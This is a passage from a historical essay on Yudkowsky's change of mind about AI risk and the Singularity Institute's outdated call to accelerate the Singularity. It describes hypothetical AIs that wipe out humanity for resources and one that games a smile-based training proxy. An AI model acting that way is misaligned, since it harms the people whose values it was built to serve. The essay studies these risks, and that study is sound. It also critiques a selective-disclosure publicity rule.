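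*Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008) offers an explanation for this attachment. At nine, Yudkowsky read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to predictions that the world would run out of resources. He came to see critics of new technology as the successors of people who had opposed smallpox vaccination. When someone told him that technology has risks as well as benefits, he suspected them of seeking applause or wanting to regulate technology out of existence.

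The surviving records support only parts of this story. Timelines confirms the haste, dating the launch of the Institute's own programming language, Flare, to July 2001, a month after *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky also says in 2008 that his early strategies had assumed progress towards superintelligence to be good "without a hint of danger". But in March 1999 he had called the Powers' treatment of humanity a coin flip, and *Creating Friendly AI* made humanity's future depend on Friendliness, without limiting this to an unlikely case. Perhaps he held the old theory more firmly in private than in print, or perhaps he exaggerated his younger self's foolishness to give readers a clear lesson.

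### A device from a science fiction story

Yudkowsky writes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that if he had to choose one moment when his old view broke down, it would be when he understood the general idea of an optimisation process.

In 2002 Yudkowsky was writing a long paper on how natural selection, which lacks foresight, produced human intelligence, which has it. A reader named Emil Gilliam remarked that Yudkowsky's design for an AI looked a lot like his description of a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would probably be too difficult for human engineers. A plot device in a story he was trying to write changed his mind. The device was a physical effect that made a certain outcome happen by constraining the events leading up to it. It did not think and had not evolved, yet it steered events as reliably as a mind could. With this third example alongside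 natural selection and human intelligence, he saw that each one "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

Yudkowsky thought the word "goal" had misled him. It brings to mind a person who wants something, and a person can always change their mind about wanting it. The question of whether it would change its mind hardly arises for a process described only by the outcomes it steers toward.

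He then re-examined his 1997 design. If the machine found no ultimate good to pursue, it would never stop gathering intelligence and resources. He concluded that it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use", and wiped out humanity in the process.

In 1998, Yudkowsky assumed that superintelligences would take people apart only for good reasons, but he later came to expect that they would do it for no reason.

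### The argument step by step

A machine could choose its actions using a model of the world and a utility function, which gives each outcome o a score, U(o). For each action a, the model would give each outcome a probability, P(o | a). The machine would then take the action with the highest expected score, the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes.

Greater intelligence gives the machine better probabilities and more actions to choose from, but it does not change U. Suppose that U counts paperclips, the usual example of a pointless goal. The machine gets ten paperclips if it leaves a valley as farmland and a million if it covers the valley with factories, which would starve the inhabitants, so it builds the factories. A cleverer machine might find a way to make a billion. It would also understand better how much the inhabitants want to live, and could use this to predict how they would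 resist, but their survival would still add nothing to its score.

Yudkowsky also held that very few scoring rules lead to a future people would want. A good future has many requirements, and a powerful optimiser will give up whatever its rule omits to get slightly more of what the rule includes. In an invented example, if a good future has twenty essential features and the designers have an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, they have only about a 12% chance of getting all twenty right.

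A machine could kill people without hating them. It has uses for the land, energy and atoms that they depend on, and if its rule gives no weight to people, it has no reason to leave those things alone. It also won't look for better values unless doing so scores well under the rule it already has.

The weakest step in the argument is the one about how few scoring rules are good. People do not choose a scoring rule at random, so the proportion of bad rules is not the probability of building a bad machine. The 12% in the illustration also depends on the twenty features being independent. If designers can get a machine to learn human values as a whole, the features will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of getting all of them right could be as high as 90%. Yudkowsky attempted something like this in his 2001 design. The argument therefore gives strong reason to expect a bad outcome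 by default, when nobody has made such an attempt, but weaker reason to expect a serious attempt to fail.

### Does intelligence bring morality?

As a teenager, Yudkowsky believed that superintelligence "would necessarily imply supermorality". In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), he traces this partly to his irritation with parents who told him that experience mattered more than intelligence. When someone objected that clever people are not always good, he took it as another attempt to play down intelligence. He reasoned that he had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and that nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. But the chimpanzee example shows at most that a mind needs intelligence to have ethics like ours, not that intelligence is enough.

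In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he finds two further mistakes in his more formal argument. He had treated value as something outcomes contain, so that life was meaningless if every outcome scored zero. But a decision depends only on the differences between outcomes. If every outcome scored 100, life would be full of meaning, yet that possibility would still have no effect on the decision. He had also assumed that any logic able to compel every possible mind to act must be what people mean by "right". But such logic might compel them all to do something terrible, and the right thing to do might motivate only those who already cared about it.

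Someone who still expects intelligence to bring morality can reply that a mind need not have a fixed scoring rule. A commenter called Roko raised this objection under *My Naturalistic Awakening*. Roko had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become optimisers of this kind. As a mind grows more intelligent, it outgrows its old description of the world, so a rule that scores the states in that description will soon be out of date. A believer in moral truth can add that when a mind's concepts change, it has to decide what its old goals now mean, and can then ask which goals are worth having. If moral facts exist, and if understanding them is enough to move a rational mind, then the most intelligent minds should come closest to acting on them.

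Another reader told Roko that any behaviour can be described as following a scoring rule. Roko had imagined a program that switches a universe back and forth between two states, A and B, for ever. No pair of scores for A and B explains why it keeps switching. The reader suggested scoring alternation 1 and everything else 0. Roko pointed out that if a rule may score whole histories, every agent trivially has one. Such a rule can describe the program after the fact, but it gives no reason to expect a new mind to behave like a paperclip maker. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not maximise expected utility, but he stood by his insight.

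Roko's objection weakens the claim that every advanced mind will keep its original goals, but it does not show which goals a mind will end up with if its goals can change. The reply from moral truth also assumes that moral truths would motivate a machine that did not already care about them, which is its least supported part. Even J. Storrs Hall, who was optimistic about machine morality, did not rely on intelligence alone to make machines moral. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, an essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, he wrote that an AI without a conscience would be "a superhuman psychopath", and that someone would almost certainly build one, probably within two decades.

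Yudkowsky's argument also has a gap. If a paperclip maker is possible, then superintelligence does not necessarily bring morality, and his earlier certainty that it would was wrong. But that possibility is little help in predicting which machine people will build first. For that, he also needed assumptions about how programmers would choose goals and how often they would fail.

### The decision to stop

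In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky says that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 proposals and realised that carrying them out would have been disastrous. He did not let himself say that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have been self-important. But he also rejected the excuse that he had never had any code to run, because he had "proposed and intended to build the gun", load it and pull the trigger.

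Yudkowsky compares his earlier attitude to that of teenagers who do not wear seat belts. They know they can die in a car crash, but the danger does not feel real to them. He had accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, yet he still felt that if people survived long enough to reach the Singularity, it would be too intelligent to go wrong. Even after he started work on Friendly AI, he did not feel that it could fail.

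This undid his old argument for hurrying. His 1999 figures gave hurrying a 15% chance of a good outcome, but that depended on a 50% chance that the machine would turn out well. If a machine with the wrong goals is almost certain to kill everyone, the chance of a good outcome from hurrying is close to zero, and a slower plan with even a 5% chance is better.

He now decided to "stop". In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008), he describes throwing out all his old theories and studying probability and decision theory. He took the physicist E. T. Jaynes as his model, whose textbook shows that every legitimate way of working out a probability gives the same answer. Yudkowsky wanted to understand Friendly AI so thoroughly that he could see why a design had to be the way it was. He had previously relied on ideas that seemed good, but he no longer expected to survive building an AI that way. He could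 not remember whether he had read Jaynes before or after the day he recognised his mistake.

He stopped trying to program an AI but still intended to build one. According to Timelines, the Institute cancelled Flare in 2003, and in April of that year Yudkowsky told supporters that it needed "extremely bright programmers", whom he hoped to attract with a book about rationality. He also still felt a sense of urgency. One commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quotes a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence if someone would provide at least a hundred million dollars a year. He preferred to work on AI because nobody was paying enough attention to support that research and "Moore's Law goes on ticking", meaning that computers were steadily becoming more powerful.

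Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments that the new policy was risky too. He expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably be too late to affect anything. He also thought that people who worked on safety without a concrete design would miss important problems. Yudkowsky replied that safety work could not be separated from design, since making an AI do the right thing is part of designing it. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, argued that there is no point in building powerful AI sooner unless you know that the outcome will be good.

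Nesov's point justifies one group in refusing to build a machine it does not understand, but it does not resolve Legg's worry, because that group's restraint will not stop anyone else. Yudkowsky had used that worry to defend his own haste. He now thought researchers who used it could imagine losing a race much more vividly than killing six billion people.

### Danger and benefit in one chapter

Yudkowsky put the case to a wider academic audience in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. According to Timelines, he wrote the chapter in 2005 and the book came out in 2008.

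In the chapter Yudkowsky criticises optimists and pessimists for the same mistake, which he calls the giant cheesecake fallacy. A superintelligence able to bake cheesecakes the size of cities would fill the future with them only if it also wanted to. People skip that step when they argue that AI will cure diseases, or wipe out humanity, because it could. He argues that possible minds vary far more than human minds do, so a general statement about what "AIs" want is almost certainly false.

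The good outcome is harder to bring about than the bad one, because people have to aim a very powerful process at a small target, and missing it is enough to cause harm. Yudkowsky wrote in a famous line that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that people are made of atoms it could use for something else.

Yudkowsky divided failures to build a beneficial AI into two kinds. In a philosophical failure, people build what they meant to build, but it turns out to be the wrong thing. In a technical failure, the machine does not do what they thought it would. His example of a technical failure was a proposal to train an AI to value human happiness by showing it smiling faces. The training might succeed in the laboratory, but a superintelligence might later fill the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiles. The designers would have seen nothing wrong in the laboratory, because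 the easiest way to get smiles there was to make people happy.

The chapter's optimism rests on the same assumptions. If self-improvement is fast, the first AI to take off may gain such a lead that its goals determine everyone's future. This is terrible if the goals are wrong, but it also means that one careful project could secure a good outcome without worldwide agreement. Yudkowsky thought a ban would need unanimous support, which he considered impossible to get, but he still hoped to influence which technologies came first. He wanted researchers to start training for work on Friendly AI years before anyone urgently needed them. He wrote that "it would be nice if we knew how to build a nice AI", a much more modest statement than his 2001 claims about programmer-hours.

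### When did he change his mind?

Many summaries give 2005 as the date of the change, which is later than any date Yudkowsky gives.

| Source | Written | Date and content of the change |
|---|---|---|
| *Creating Friendly AI* | January–June 2001 | By 2001: most unFriendly AI would cause extinction, but the remedy is cheap |
| *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* | September 2008 | Late 2002: his plans of 1997 would have killed everyone |
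| *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* | Last updated 2020 | 2000–2003, with the "final catastrophic enlightenment" in 2003 |
| Many later summaries | Various | 2005: the Institute turns from building AI to the risks of AI |

The 2001 document is the most important evidence for the early part of the change. According to its version history, Yudkowsky put a draft section on Friendly AI online on 16 January 2001, less than six months after the Institute's founding, and the text had grown almost fivefold by June. The surviving copy is a later reissue with one reference dated 2002 and another accessed in 2012, so an editor has at least updated the citations. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single phrase, but Yudkowsky discusses failure throughout the document.

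The evidence for the later part is mostly memory. Yudkowsky admits in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he is unsure of the order of events and even the year, and that people who were present had already corrected him once. One reader of the post thought most of this had happened about a year earlier, and recalled feeling intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out. Flare's cancellation in 2003 is consistent with either late 2002 or 2003, so the choice between them hardly matters.

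More importantly, the sources give dates for different beliefs. By early 2001 Yudkowsky thought that a badly designed superintelligence could exterminate humanity, and that good design could prevent this fairly easily. By 2003 he thought that his own earlier design would certainly have exterminated humanity, and that he did not yet know how to make a safe one. The 2005 date probably comes from the Institute's move from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February of that year. By then Yudkowsky had thought the default outcome would be bad for at least a year, and more likely for two or longer.

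## Did the Singularity Institute's public statements match what its staff believed?

By 2003 Yudkowsky had turned against his early plans for reaching superintelligence at almost any risk. Yet in 2011 the Institute still stated on its website that it existed "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity in order to hasten its human benefits". Two readers, five years apart, could not reconcile this sentence with what else they had heard about the Institute, and both asked for an explanation. Rules for publicity that Yudkowsky wrote before the Institute existed may partly explain the mismatch.

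### The rules in *The Plan to Singularity*

Yudkowsky put the Plan's rules for publicity under the heading "memetics", by which he meant the deliberate spreading of ideas. Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, announced the Plan on 1 January 2000 and included a table of contents that listed the publicity sections, almost seven months before the Institute was founded. In a later note, he marked much of the Plan as obsolete, naming the open-source strategy, the timetable, the proposed AI industry and the steps for founding an institute, but not the rules for publicity.

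Yudkowsky wanted to recruit supporters without creating opponents. The safest path he could imagine involved rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley and programmers who believed in seed AI, while politicians and television producers never noticed the idea. He thought this was probably impossible because somebody would spread the idea anyway. He also saw no point in toning down advanced websites, because people inclined to oppose the Singularity would accuse its supporters of plotting the end of humanity "regardless of whether or not we admit to it". He allowed that some toning down might be worthwhile in introductory pages and printed articles.

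Yudkowsky divided writing about the Singularity into three levels. "First-step documents" were magazine articles, television interviews and any web pages that outside sites linked to, and most of their readers would never have heard of the Singularity. These documents would send interested readers to "second-step" websites, which would lead the most persistent to the third level, which covered everything else. He classed his essay "Staring into the Singularity" as second-step and the Plan as third-step.

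How much a document should reveal depended on the reader's "future shock level", Yudkowsky's scale for the most advanced technology a person can comfortably think about. A beginner could read about nanotechnology and AI in a first-step document, but not about the superintelligent Powers.

He knew that this broke with the habits of scientists, who are supposed to mention every objection to their claims. He also conceded that journalists traditionally regard giving a partial account to make a better impression as a form of lying. He wrote that this view would have been hard to argue with in 1990, but that a writer could now print a web address where anyone who wanted the rest could read it.

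Instead of requiring completeness, Yudkowsky proposed a rule he called "invariance under the whole story". A writer may leave things out and change the scale of what readers imagine, but the logic and the emotions must stay the same when readers learn the rest. He gave the example of his own expectation that Powers born from AI would rewrite the solar system molecule by molecule. Under his rule, an introductory article could speak vaguely of help from transhuman minds, but it could not describe a group of intelligence-enhanced humans making scientific advances. He did not expect that to happen, and a reader who later learned of his real plans would realise he had never believed it.

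The rule forbids false statements but lets a writer leave a reader's false belief uncorrected. Yudkowsky expected each beginner to picture whatever outcome they could cope with. He thought that if they later found out about the Powers, they would blame their own imagination rather than feel deceived. Some surely would feel deceived, since he had predicted their mistake and arranged the text around it.

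A short version that left out the risk of extinction would fail this test, because Yudkowsky listed "the same risks" and "the same fears" among the things that must not change between the short version and the full one. In 1999 he had called the Powers' treatment of humanity a coin flip. A reader who knows only about the benefits will conclude that sooner is better, but might reasonably prefer to wait after learning about the coin flip, so omitting the risk also changes the logic. Beginners can understand extinction, and a writer can say "this could also kill us all" without explaining the Powers.

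Yudkowsky's advice about the order of presentation is more permissive. He wanted readers to respond to the exciting parts of the Singularity before they met a long discussion of the drawbacks, most of which he considered moot. But he wrote that it would be unethical to let people grow attached to the hope and then use that attachment to persuade them that there were no risks. This advice lets a writer put the risks on a later page. Yudkowsky also estimated, however, that it took at least a thousand readers to produce one helpful Singularitarian, and many of the other 999 would never open that page.

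### "Why Work Toward the Singularity"

On 1 October 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) announced a large amount of new material on the Institute's site in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*. It included two main pages, "What is the Singularity?" and "Why Work Toward the Singularity", along with a list of frequently asked questions and twelve short introductions, one of them to Friendly AI. The two pages replaced an older introduction that he called outdated and had taken offline. LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* lists both pages among Yudkowsky's writings.

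Yudkowsky published the page sixteen months after he had warned of extinction in *Creating Friendly AI*, so it was not left over from the Institute's founding. He later said that he recognised in "late 2002" that his own early plans would have been disastrous, so this recognition may have come weeks before or after the page went up.

Technology Liberation Front's *singularity summit 09* (2009) includes a long extract from the opening. In it, Yudkowsky asks why the Singularity is worth "doing", and guesses that many supporters feel they have "the chance to win a victory for humanity". He compares asking for specific benefits to asking Benjamin Franklin to predict electronic circuits from his experiments with electricity. He argues that nobody can set an upper limit on what superintelligence might achieve, but that it is possible to set a lower one. If people can see how more or faster human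 thinking could solve a problem, then a smarter mind can probably solve it too. As a lighter example, he says that advanced nanotechnology would let people make a million tons of bananas on a whim, and that greater intelligence might also help them work out whether doing so was worthwhile.

In the extract, Yudkowsky argues from what a mind could do without asking whether it would want to, a mistake he later named the giant cheesecake fallacy. A mind that can cure a disease will cure it only if it also wants to. He hints that things could go wrong when he says that humanity's victory depends on "making the right choices for the right reasons", but he does not say what happens after the wrong choices.

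Further down the page, the Institute stated that its purpose was to hasten the Singularity's benefits, to "close the window of vulnerability" during which humanity's technology grows but its intelligence does not, and to "protect the integrity of the Singularity" by ensuring that the people who built it understood what they were doing. Later critics tended to quote only the part about benefits. The "window of vulnerability" was a milder way of describing the old fear of nanotechnological war, so the page did give danger as a reason for speed, but the danger was that superintelligence would not arrive in time. Only the clause about integrity addressed the danger from superintelligence itself, and it mentioned responsibilities but not death.

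Yudkowsky stressed action on the new page partly because of an argument he was having with Kurzweil that summer. In June, Yudkowsky (2002) complained in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* that Kurzweil cared only about predicting the Singularity and met any suggestion of influencing it with "blank incomprehension". On the page, he described the Singularity as "something that we can actually go out and do", rather than something that inevitably happens to humanity. The argument does not explain why he left out the reason that influence mattered so much, which was that the Singularity could go badly.

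The page was prominent and long-lived. A blog post called *Yudkowsky* (2005) reproduces the November 2005 version of Wikipedia's article on the Institute, and the article describes the two new pages as the Institute's "two main introductory pieces". In October 2009 the page was on the suggested reading list for the Institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. That month Technology Liberation Front, a blog opposed to the regulation of technology, singled it out for praise. The page was still online in 2011, more than eight years after Yudkowsky announced it.

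### Kip Werking and the director

The first of the two complaints was a reader's comment on a blog post about the first Singularity Summit. The post, Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, quoted a description of the Singularity as "neither utopian or dystopian". On 6 April 2006, Kip Werking replied that it would almost certainly be one or the other, and that the Institute's members seemed far too confident that it would be utopian.

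Michael Anissimov was astonished and replied the next morning. According to the Wikipedia article, he had become the Institute's advocacy director in 2004 and gone full-time in August 2005. "Everyone is horribly afraid that the Singularity will be a disaster", he wrote, adding that they spent much of their time arguing that it was more likely to go wrong than right.

Werking was willing to believe him but found it puzzling that people who dreaded the Singularity were putting enormous energy into making it happen. One reason he could see was that a group that cared about Friendly AI might get there before one that did not, but he thought it was at best unclear whether hastening the Singularity was better than postponing it.

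Tyler Emerson, the executive director since March 2004, replied twice on 8 April. He wrote that "optimism about the Singularity" was a notion completely foreign to him, and that it was absurd to say the Institute was obsessed with making a dreadful event happen. He said the Institute intended to find out whether Friendly AI was a workable way to ensure an acceptable intelligence explosion, and to build a Friendly AI if the research showed that it was.

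That afternoon Werking posted five quotations from "Why Work Toward the Singularity", including the whole statement of purpose. He pointed out that none of them made the case for acceleration conditional. He wrote that the article might no longer represent the Institute's position, but that if he had the wrong impression, "perhaps that is not entirely my fault".

Emerson accepted that the quoted text was misleading. He said some of the site's content was "four or five years out of date", and that the staff hoped to revise it after the conference and some new hires, if that was the best use of their time. He suggested reading "Friendly AI" wherever the page had "singularity". He was not confident that the intelligence explosion would go well or that it would go badly, but he was more confident of one than the other. His wording was tangled, but he seems to have meant that a bad result was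 more likely.

Two days later Werking replied that Emerson's substitution did not help, because the quotations still contained no reservations. He said he now understood the Institute's intentions better, but not the combination of pessimism and enthusiasm. Emerson thanked him and ended the discussion.

The page failed by Yudkowsky's own rule, because the logic changed when Werking went from the introductory text to the whole story, as told by two staff members. He had first read about a benefit to hasten, and then learned of a danger that might or might not have a remedy.

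### Giles and the donors

In 2011 someone writing as Giles, apparently after promising the Institute a donation, found the same statement of purpose on the site and posted about it on LessWrong, the forum that had grown up around Yudkowsky's essays. Giles thought its gung-ho tone clashed with the rest of the website. Giles had asked the Institute about that sentence and been told by email that it no longer reflected the Institute's position.

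Giles worried that the Institute's website would discourage donations. He thought prospective donors who had just heard that AI may destroy the world would look for a reason not to believe it, or at least not to donate. A strange sentence on an official page could give them one, as could an out-of-date website for an organisation that hoped to shape the future of humanity. Giles therefore urged supporters to offer to fix the site themselves, because if the Institute spent donations on it, its accounts would show less spending on saving the world.

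Louie Helm, who gave an Institute email address, agreed in the comments that parts of the site were out of date. He asked Giles to list the pages that needed changing and suggest wording that fitted the Institute's actual values, since an outsider could spot the inconsistencies more easily. But an outsider can notice that two statements conflict without knowing which one the staff believe. One would-be volunteer said they didn't know the Institute's current positions well enough to correct the text, and a more experienced one suggested looking in its recent publications.

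Another commenter argued that there was nothing to correct, because "Singularity" was short for a positive Singularity when the Institute wrote the sentence. In this commenter's view, the Institute had since been so successful in warning about negative Singularities that its old text now looked wrong. The commenter referred to the Institute in the third person and offered no documents, so readers can only treat the claim as an interpretation of the page.

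Someone replied with more of the page to show that the author really had been recommending speed. According to the passage, the right support might help humanity reach this future a few years earlier and save millions of people who would otherwise have died. Someone else defended speed on the grounds that AI was a race and a team that slowed down alone would lose. Giles answered that the issue was whether the website reflected what the Institute believed, not which strategy was best. A supporter of speed then conceded that hastening "human benefits" sounded like a bad reason for it, and that anyone who gave that reason was probably confused or not telling the truth.

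Giles later wrote in a note on the post that it no longer reflected their attitude, and that they had volunteered to help with the website and anything else that needed doing.

### How the gap arose

The Institute itself blamed neglect, which is part of the explanation. Its staff was tiny, and Emerson and Anissimov both started more than a year after Yudkowsky published the page. The page was three and a half years old, slightly less than Emerson's estimate of four or five, but he was speaking of the site in general.

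Even if the staff neglected the site, people did look at it. *The SIAI Voice* (2004), a newsletter the Singularity Institute sent to supporters that May, opened with a campaign for the website and featured the companion page, "What is the Singularity?". Five years later, the Summit's reading list directed newcomers to "Why Work Toward the Singularity" itself. The problem was also known, since Emerson had seen the offending sentence quoted in full in April 2006. Deleting it would have taken a few minutes, but nobody did so in the next five years. This suggests that the staff cared little about their introductory text, not that they still agreed with it.

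Neglect also explains only why the sentence survived, not why it was worded that way in October 2002. The most straightforward explanation for the wording is that it was close to what Yudkowsky then thought. In *Creating Friendly AI* he had been very confident that programmers could make AI safe with little extra effort, and someone who believes this can sincerely ask for speed. The page described the outcome if AI was made safe and left out the default outcome. When Yudkowsky lost his confidence that AI would be easy to make safe, the unchanged wording became misleading.

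The public language of 2002 was close to the language insiders had used among themselves three years earlier. *LIST* (1999), which announced a restricted mailing list for Singularitarians, describes them as people interested in bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible". The list was a private forum for people already committed to the project, who did not need reassurance.

Emerson gives some support to the theory that "positive" was left unstated. He advised reading "singularity" as "Friendly AI", which is nearly the same idea, five years before the LessWrong commenter proposed it. The substitution works well in places. For example, it sounds quite sensible for an institute to exist to accelerate the arrival of Friendly AI in order to hasten its human benefits.

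The Institute's definition of "Singularity" did not require the outcome to be positive. In March 2002 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that the Singularity is artificial intelligence and intelligence amplification "by definition". In April 2004 the blogger Nova, in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, copied a definition from the Institute's site that mentioned only creating smarter-than-human intelligence and the present model of the future breaking down afterwards. On the same site the Institute described itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". Together, those two statements commit it to creating smarter-than-human minds, good or bad. Yudkowsky later wrote on his own website that "Singularity" had a much narrower meaning when the Institute began, but he was contrasting that meaning with Moore's law and other loose uses of the word, and did not say that it had once meant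 only good outcomes.

It is hard to read "Singularity" in the statement of purpose as meaning "good Singularity", because a Singularity that was good by definition would not need its integrity protected. By 2006 the staff were plainly not using the word that way, since Anissimov could write of a Singularity that would be a disaster. Yudkowsky probably left out "good" when he wrote the page because he expected the Singularity to be good. The missing word would then reflect his forecast, not his definition of the term.

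The advice to "accelerate the arrival of a positive Singularity" is doubtful even with the word "positive" restored. It encourages supporters to want the good outcome sooner but omits the risk that hurrying could lead to the bad one. By 2003, that risk was Yudkowsky's main objection to his own earlier plans.

A less charitable reader might suspect that the Institute told the public one thing and its friends another. The Plan's rules show that Yudkowsky had thought carefully about fitting a text to its audience, and the Institute's aims were described differently in different places. *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, a post inviting volunteers to join a programme that had started in June 2009, describes the Institute's work as "the task of averting human extinction". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues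 written under the old name, gives the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Around the same time, visitors to the introductory page read that the Institute wanted to bring the Singularity forward.

The Institute did not behave like a charity deliberately hiding its pessimism. It published *Creating Friendly AI* openly in 2001. In July 2004, according to the Wikipedia article, it launched a website about the morality of AI two days before the release of the film *I, Robot*, when it could hope to reach a broad audience. Anissimov and Emerson wrote about their fears under their own names on a public blog about life extension. When the magazine Maisonneuve (2010) described Yudkowsky's views for general readers, it called his version of the Singularity "potentially frightening" and contrasted it with Kurzweil's, which Yudkowsky thought led only to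 luxuries.

The Institute also had little to gain from understating the danger. The Wikipedia article describes its main donors as transhumanists and futurists who considered rogue AI a greater threat than biological, nuclear or nanotechnological weapons, so the danger was a reason for them to donate. Giles, too, had come to the site worried about extinction and was put off by its cheerfulness.

The page doesn't follow the Plan's advice closely, either. Yudkowsky had advised writers to keep the strangest ideas away from beginners, yet he told them about superintelligence, nanotechnology and a movement that ought to be as large as environmentalism. He left out the risk, though it would have shocked readers no more than the rest. Habit and confidence explain the omission better than caution about the audience. Still, the Plan may have made the omission easier, since it had led him to consider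 a one-sided introduction honest as long as the other side was somewhere on the Web.

The remaining possibility is that the staff disagreed and the page expressed only the optimists' views, but there is little evidence for this. Anissimov thought disaster more likely than success and claimed that "everyone" was afraid, though he may have been generalising from the colleagues and friends he talked to most. Emerson was less definite but appears to have leaned the same way. Both rejected the optimism Werking had found in the text, and no member of staff in either exchange defended the statement of purpose as written. The real disagreement was between what Yudkowsky believed when he wrote the page and what the organisation, including Yudkowsky, believed a few years later.

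By August 2011 the Institute's formal documents described it differently. The president's letter in the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) calls the organisation "a leader in studying the impact of advanced artificial intelligence" since 2000. This corrects the old page's misstatement of what the Institute was doing in 2011, but it misdescribes the Institute's past, because in 2000 the founders meant to build the AI themselves.

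### Why people who expect disaster might hurry

If the Singularity was likely to be so dreadful, Werking asked, why not spend the effort on delaying it, "even for a day"? His question does not depend on the website.

Delaying a Singularity that might go well could lose lives it would have saved. In 2006 about 150,000 people died each day, out of a world population of roughly 6.5 billion. These deaths were the basis for the page's claim about saving millions of lives by arriving a few years early. If the chance of a good result is 30%, and a good result would save everyone still alive, then a year's delay loses about 55 million people who would have had a 30% chance of rescue, an expected loss of some 16 million lives. But each percentage point added to the chance of a good result saves an expected 65 million of the people alive at the start. If the extra year of research raises the chance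 from 30% to 31%, waiting saves far more lives than it loses. The break-even point is an increase of about a quarter of a percentage point.

The argument from human benefits is weak for anyone who thinks the outcome is uncertain and research is useful. It works only if the extra time would be wasted, or if something else might destroy civilisation in the meantime. Yudkowsky had once relied on both assumptions, and the "window of vulnerability" on the page is left over from the second.

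A pessimist has a better reason to hurry, which Werking himself had mentioned: someone careless may build advanced AI first. Whether this justifies hurrying depends on how it affects the careful group's own work, as an invented example shows.

| | Chance that the careful group is first | Good result if it is | Good result if a careless group is first | Overall chance of a good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
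| The careful group does not hurry | 10% | 40% | 5% | 8.5% |
| It hurries and stays careful | 20% | 40% | 5% | 12% |
| It hurries and cuts corners | 20% | 20% | 5% | 8% |

Everyone in this example expects a disaster, whatever the careful group does. Hurrying is still worthwhile in the second row, but in the third it does slightly more harm than good, even though the group has doubled its chance of winning. With these figures, hurrying is worthwhile only if the group keeps its own chance of success above 22.5%.

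The example also shows the problem with the word "accelerate". A careful group gains by moving faster than its rivals, but if it publishes faster computing methods or makes building superintelligence fashionable, its rivals speed up too. Its chance of being first stays at 10%, and everyone has less time to learn how to make a good result likely. Accelerating the Singularity itself was therefore a poor goal for people with the fears Anissimov described, even if accelerating their own safety research was a good one.

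When he explained himself, Emerson described something closer to safety research. He wanted to hire gifted people to find out whether Friendly AI could work. He thought someone would probably build a self-improving machine eventually, a premise Werking accepted, so people would face the danger whether or not the Institute existed. Delaying the machine would require influence over every serious project in the world, while studying the problem required only money and a few researchers. On this account, pessimism gave the Institute a motive to hurry its research before someone built the machine.

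Enthusiasm is also compatible with this, because a person can think that superintelligence will probably kill everyone and that a Friendly one would be the best thing that ever happened. The wider the gap between those outcomes, the more there is to gain from improving the odds. Werking had seen the Institute use "Singularity" both for an intelligence explosion with any outcome and for one with the best outcome, so he naturally thought that its members feared and wanted the same thing.

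Werking also objected that none of this gave him personally a reason to act. He accepted that the 2008 presidential election would take place, but he did not plan to vote, because even the closest elections are decided by more than one vote. He thought his contribution for or against the Singularity would be just as worthless, unless he were Bill Gates.

The Institute had answered this on the page he was criticising. Yudkowsky wrote there that the people trying to do something about the Singularity were "a tiny handful", so each newcomer counted for more than a voter among millions. The invitation to visiting fellows makes the same argument about averting extinction, saying that with so few people involved, one person might plausibly "tip the balance". The argument is sound if the outcome depends mainly on what this small group discovers, but if it depends on decisions in large companies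 and governments, a person may double the group's strength and still change almost nothing.

Emerson's policy depended on the Institute having enough confidence in Friendly AI before building one, a condition that the quoted passages did not mention. Werking asked how much confidence the Institute would require, but Emerson gave no figure. He also did not say what the Institute would do if the research showed that Friendly AI would not work.

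## How did other writers and organisations describe the outcome?

Emerson made the Institute's plans depend on whether Friendly AI would work, but writers elsewhere rarely saw the choice that way. Most agreed that superintelligence could end in disaster but disagreed about how likely that was and who could prevent it.

### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil reached far more readers than anyone at the Institute. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI by about 2030 and the Singularity in 2045. Chalmers mentions a classification by Yudkowsky that puts Kurzweil in an "accelerating change" school and Good in an "intelligence explosion" school. Kurzweil expected machines to improve themselves, but he based his forecast mainly on long exponential trends in computing and related technologies, so it did not depend on one machine getting far ahead of the others. He expected people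 to add machine intelligence to their brains, using robots small enough to travel in the bloodstream, until most of their thinking was no longer biological.

He expected a good result in large part because of this merger. He argued that if AI develops inside human society and then inside human bodies, it will share human values because it will be part of us.

He also wrote a long chapter on the dangers, including engineered viruses, self-copying nanotechnology and hostile AI. He wanted people to develop defences against the viruses and nanotechnology faster than they developed weapons. He conceded that nothing could give people absolute protection from an AI more intelligent than they were. His best suggestion was to keep an open market, where each small advance has to win customers, so that technology would take on widely shared values.

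The merger protects people only if it happens before a machine becomes superintelligent. Kurzweil expected human-level machines about fifteen years before the Singularity, and a machine that became superintelligent in that interval would be separate from people. Even after a merger, he expected the machine part of a person's mind to become vastly more powerful than the biological part, so the person's old values would survive only if the machine part kept them. The market corrects a product's faults if customers notice them while they can still return it.

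### Bostrom's early papers

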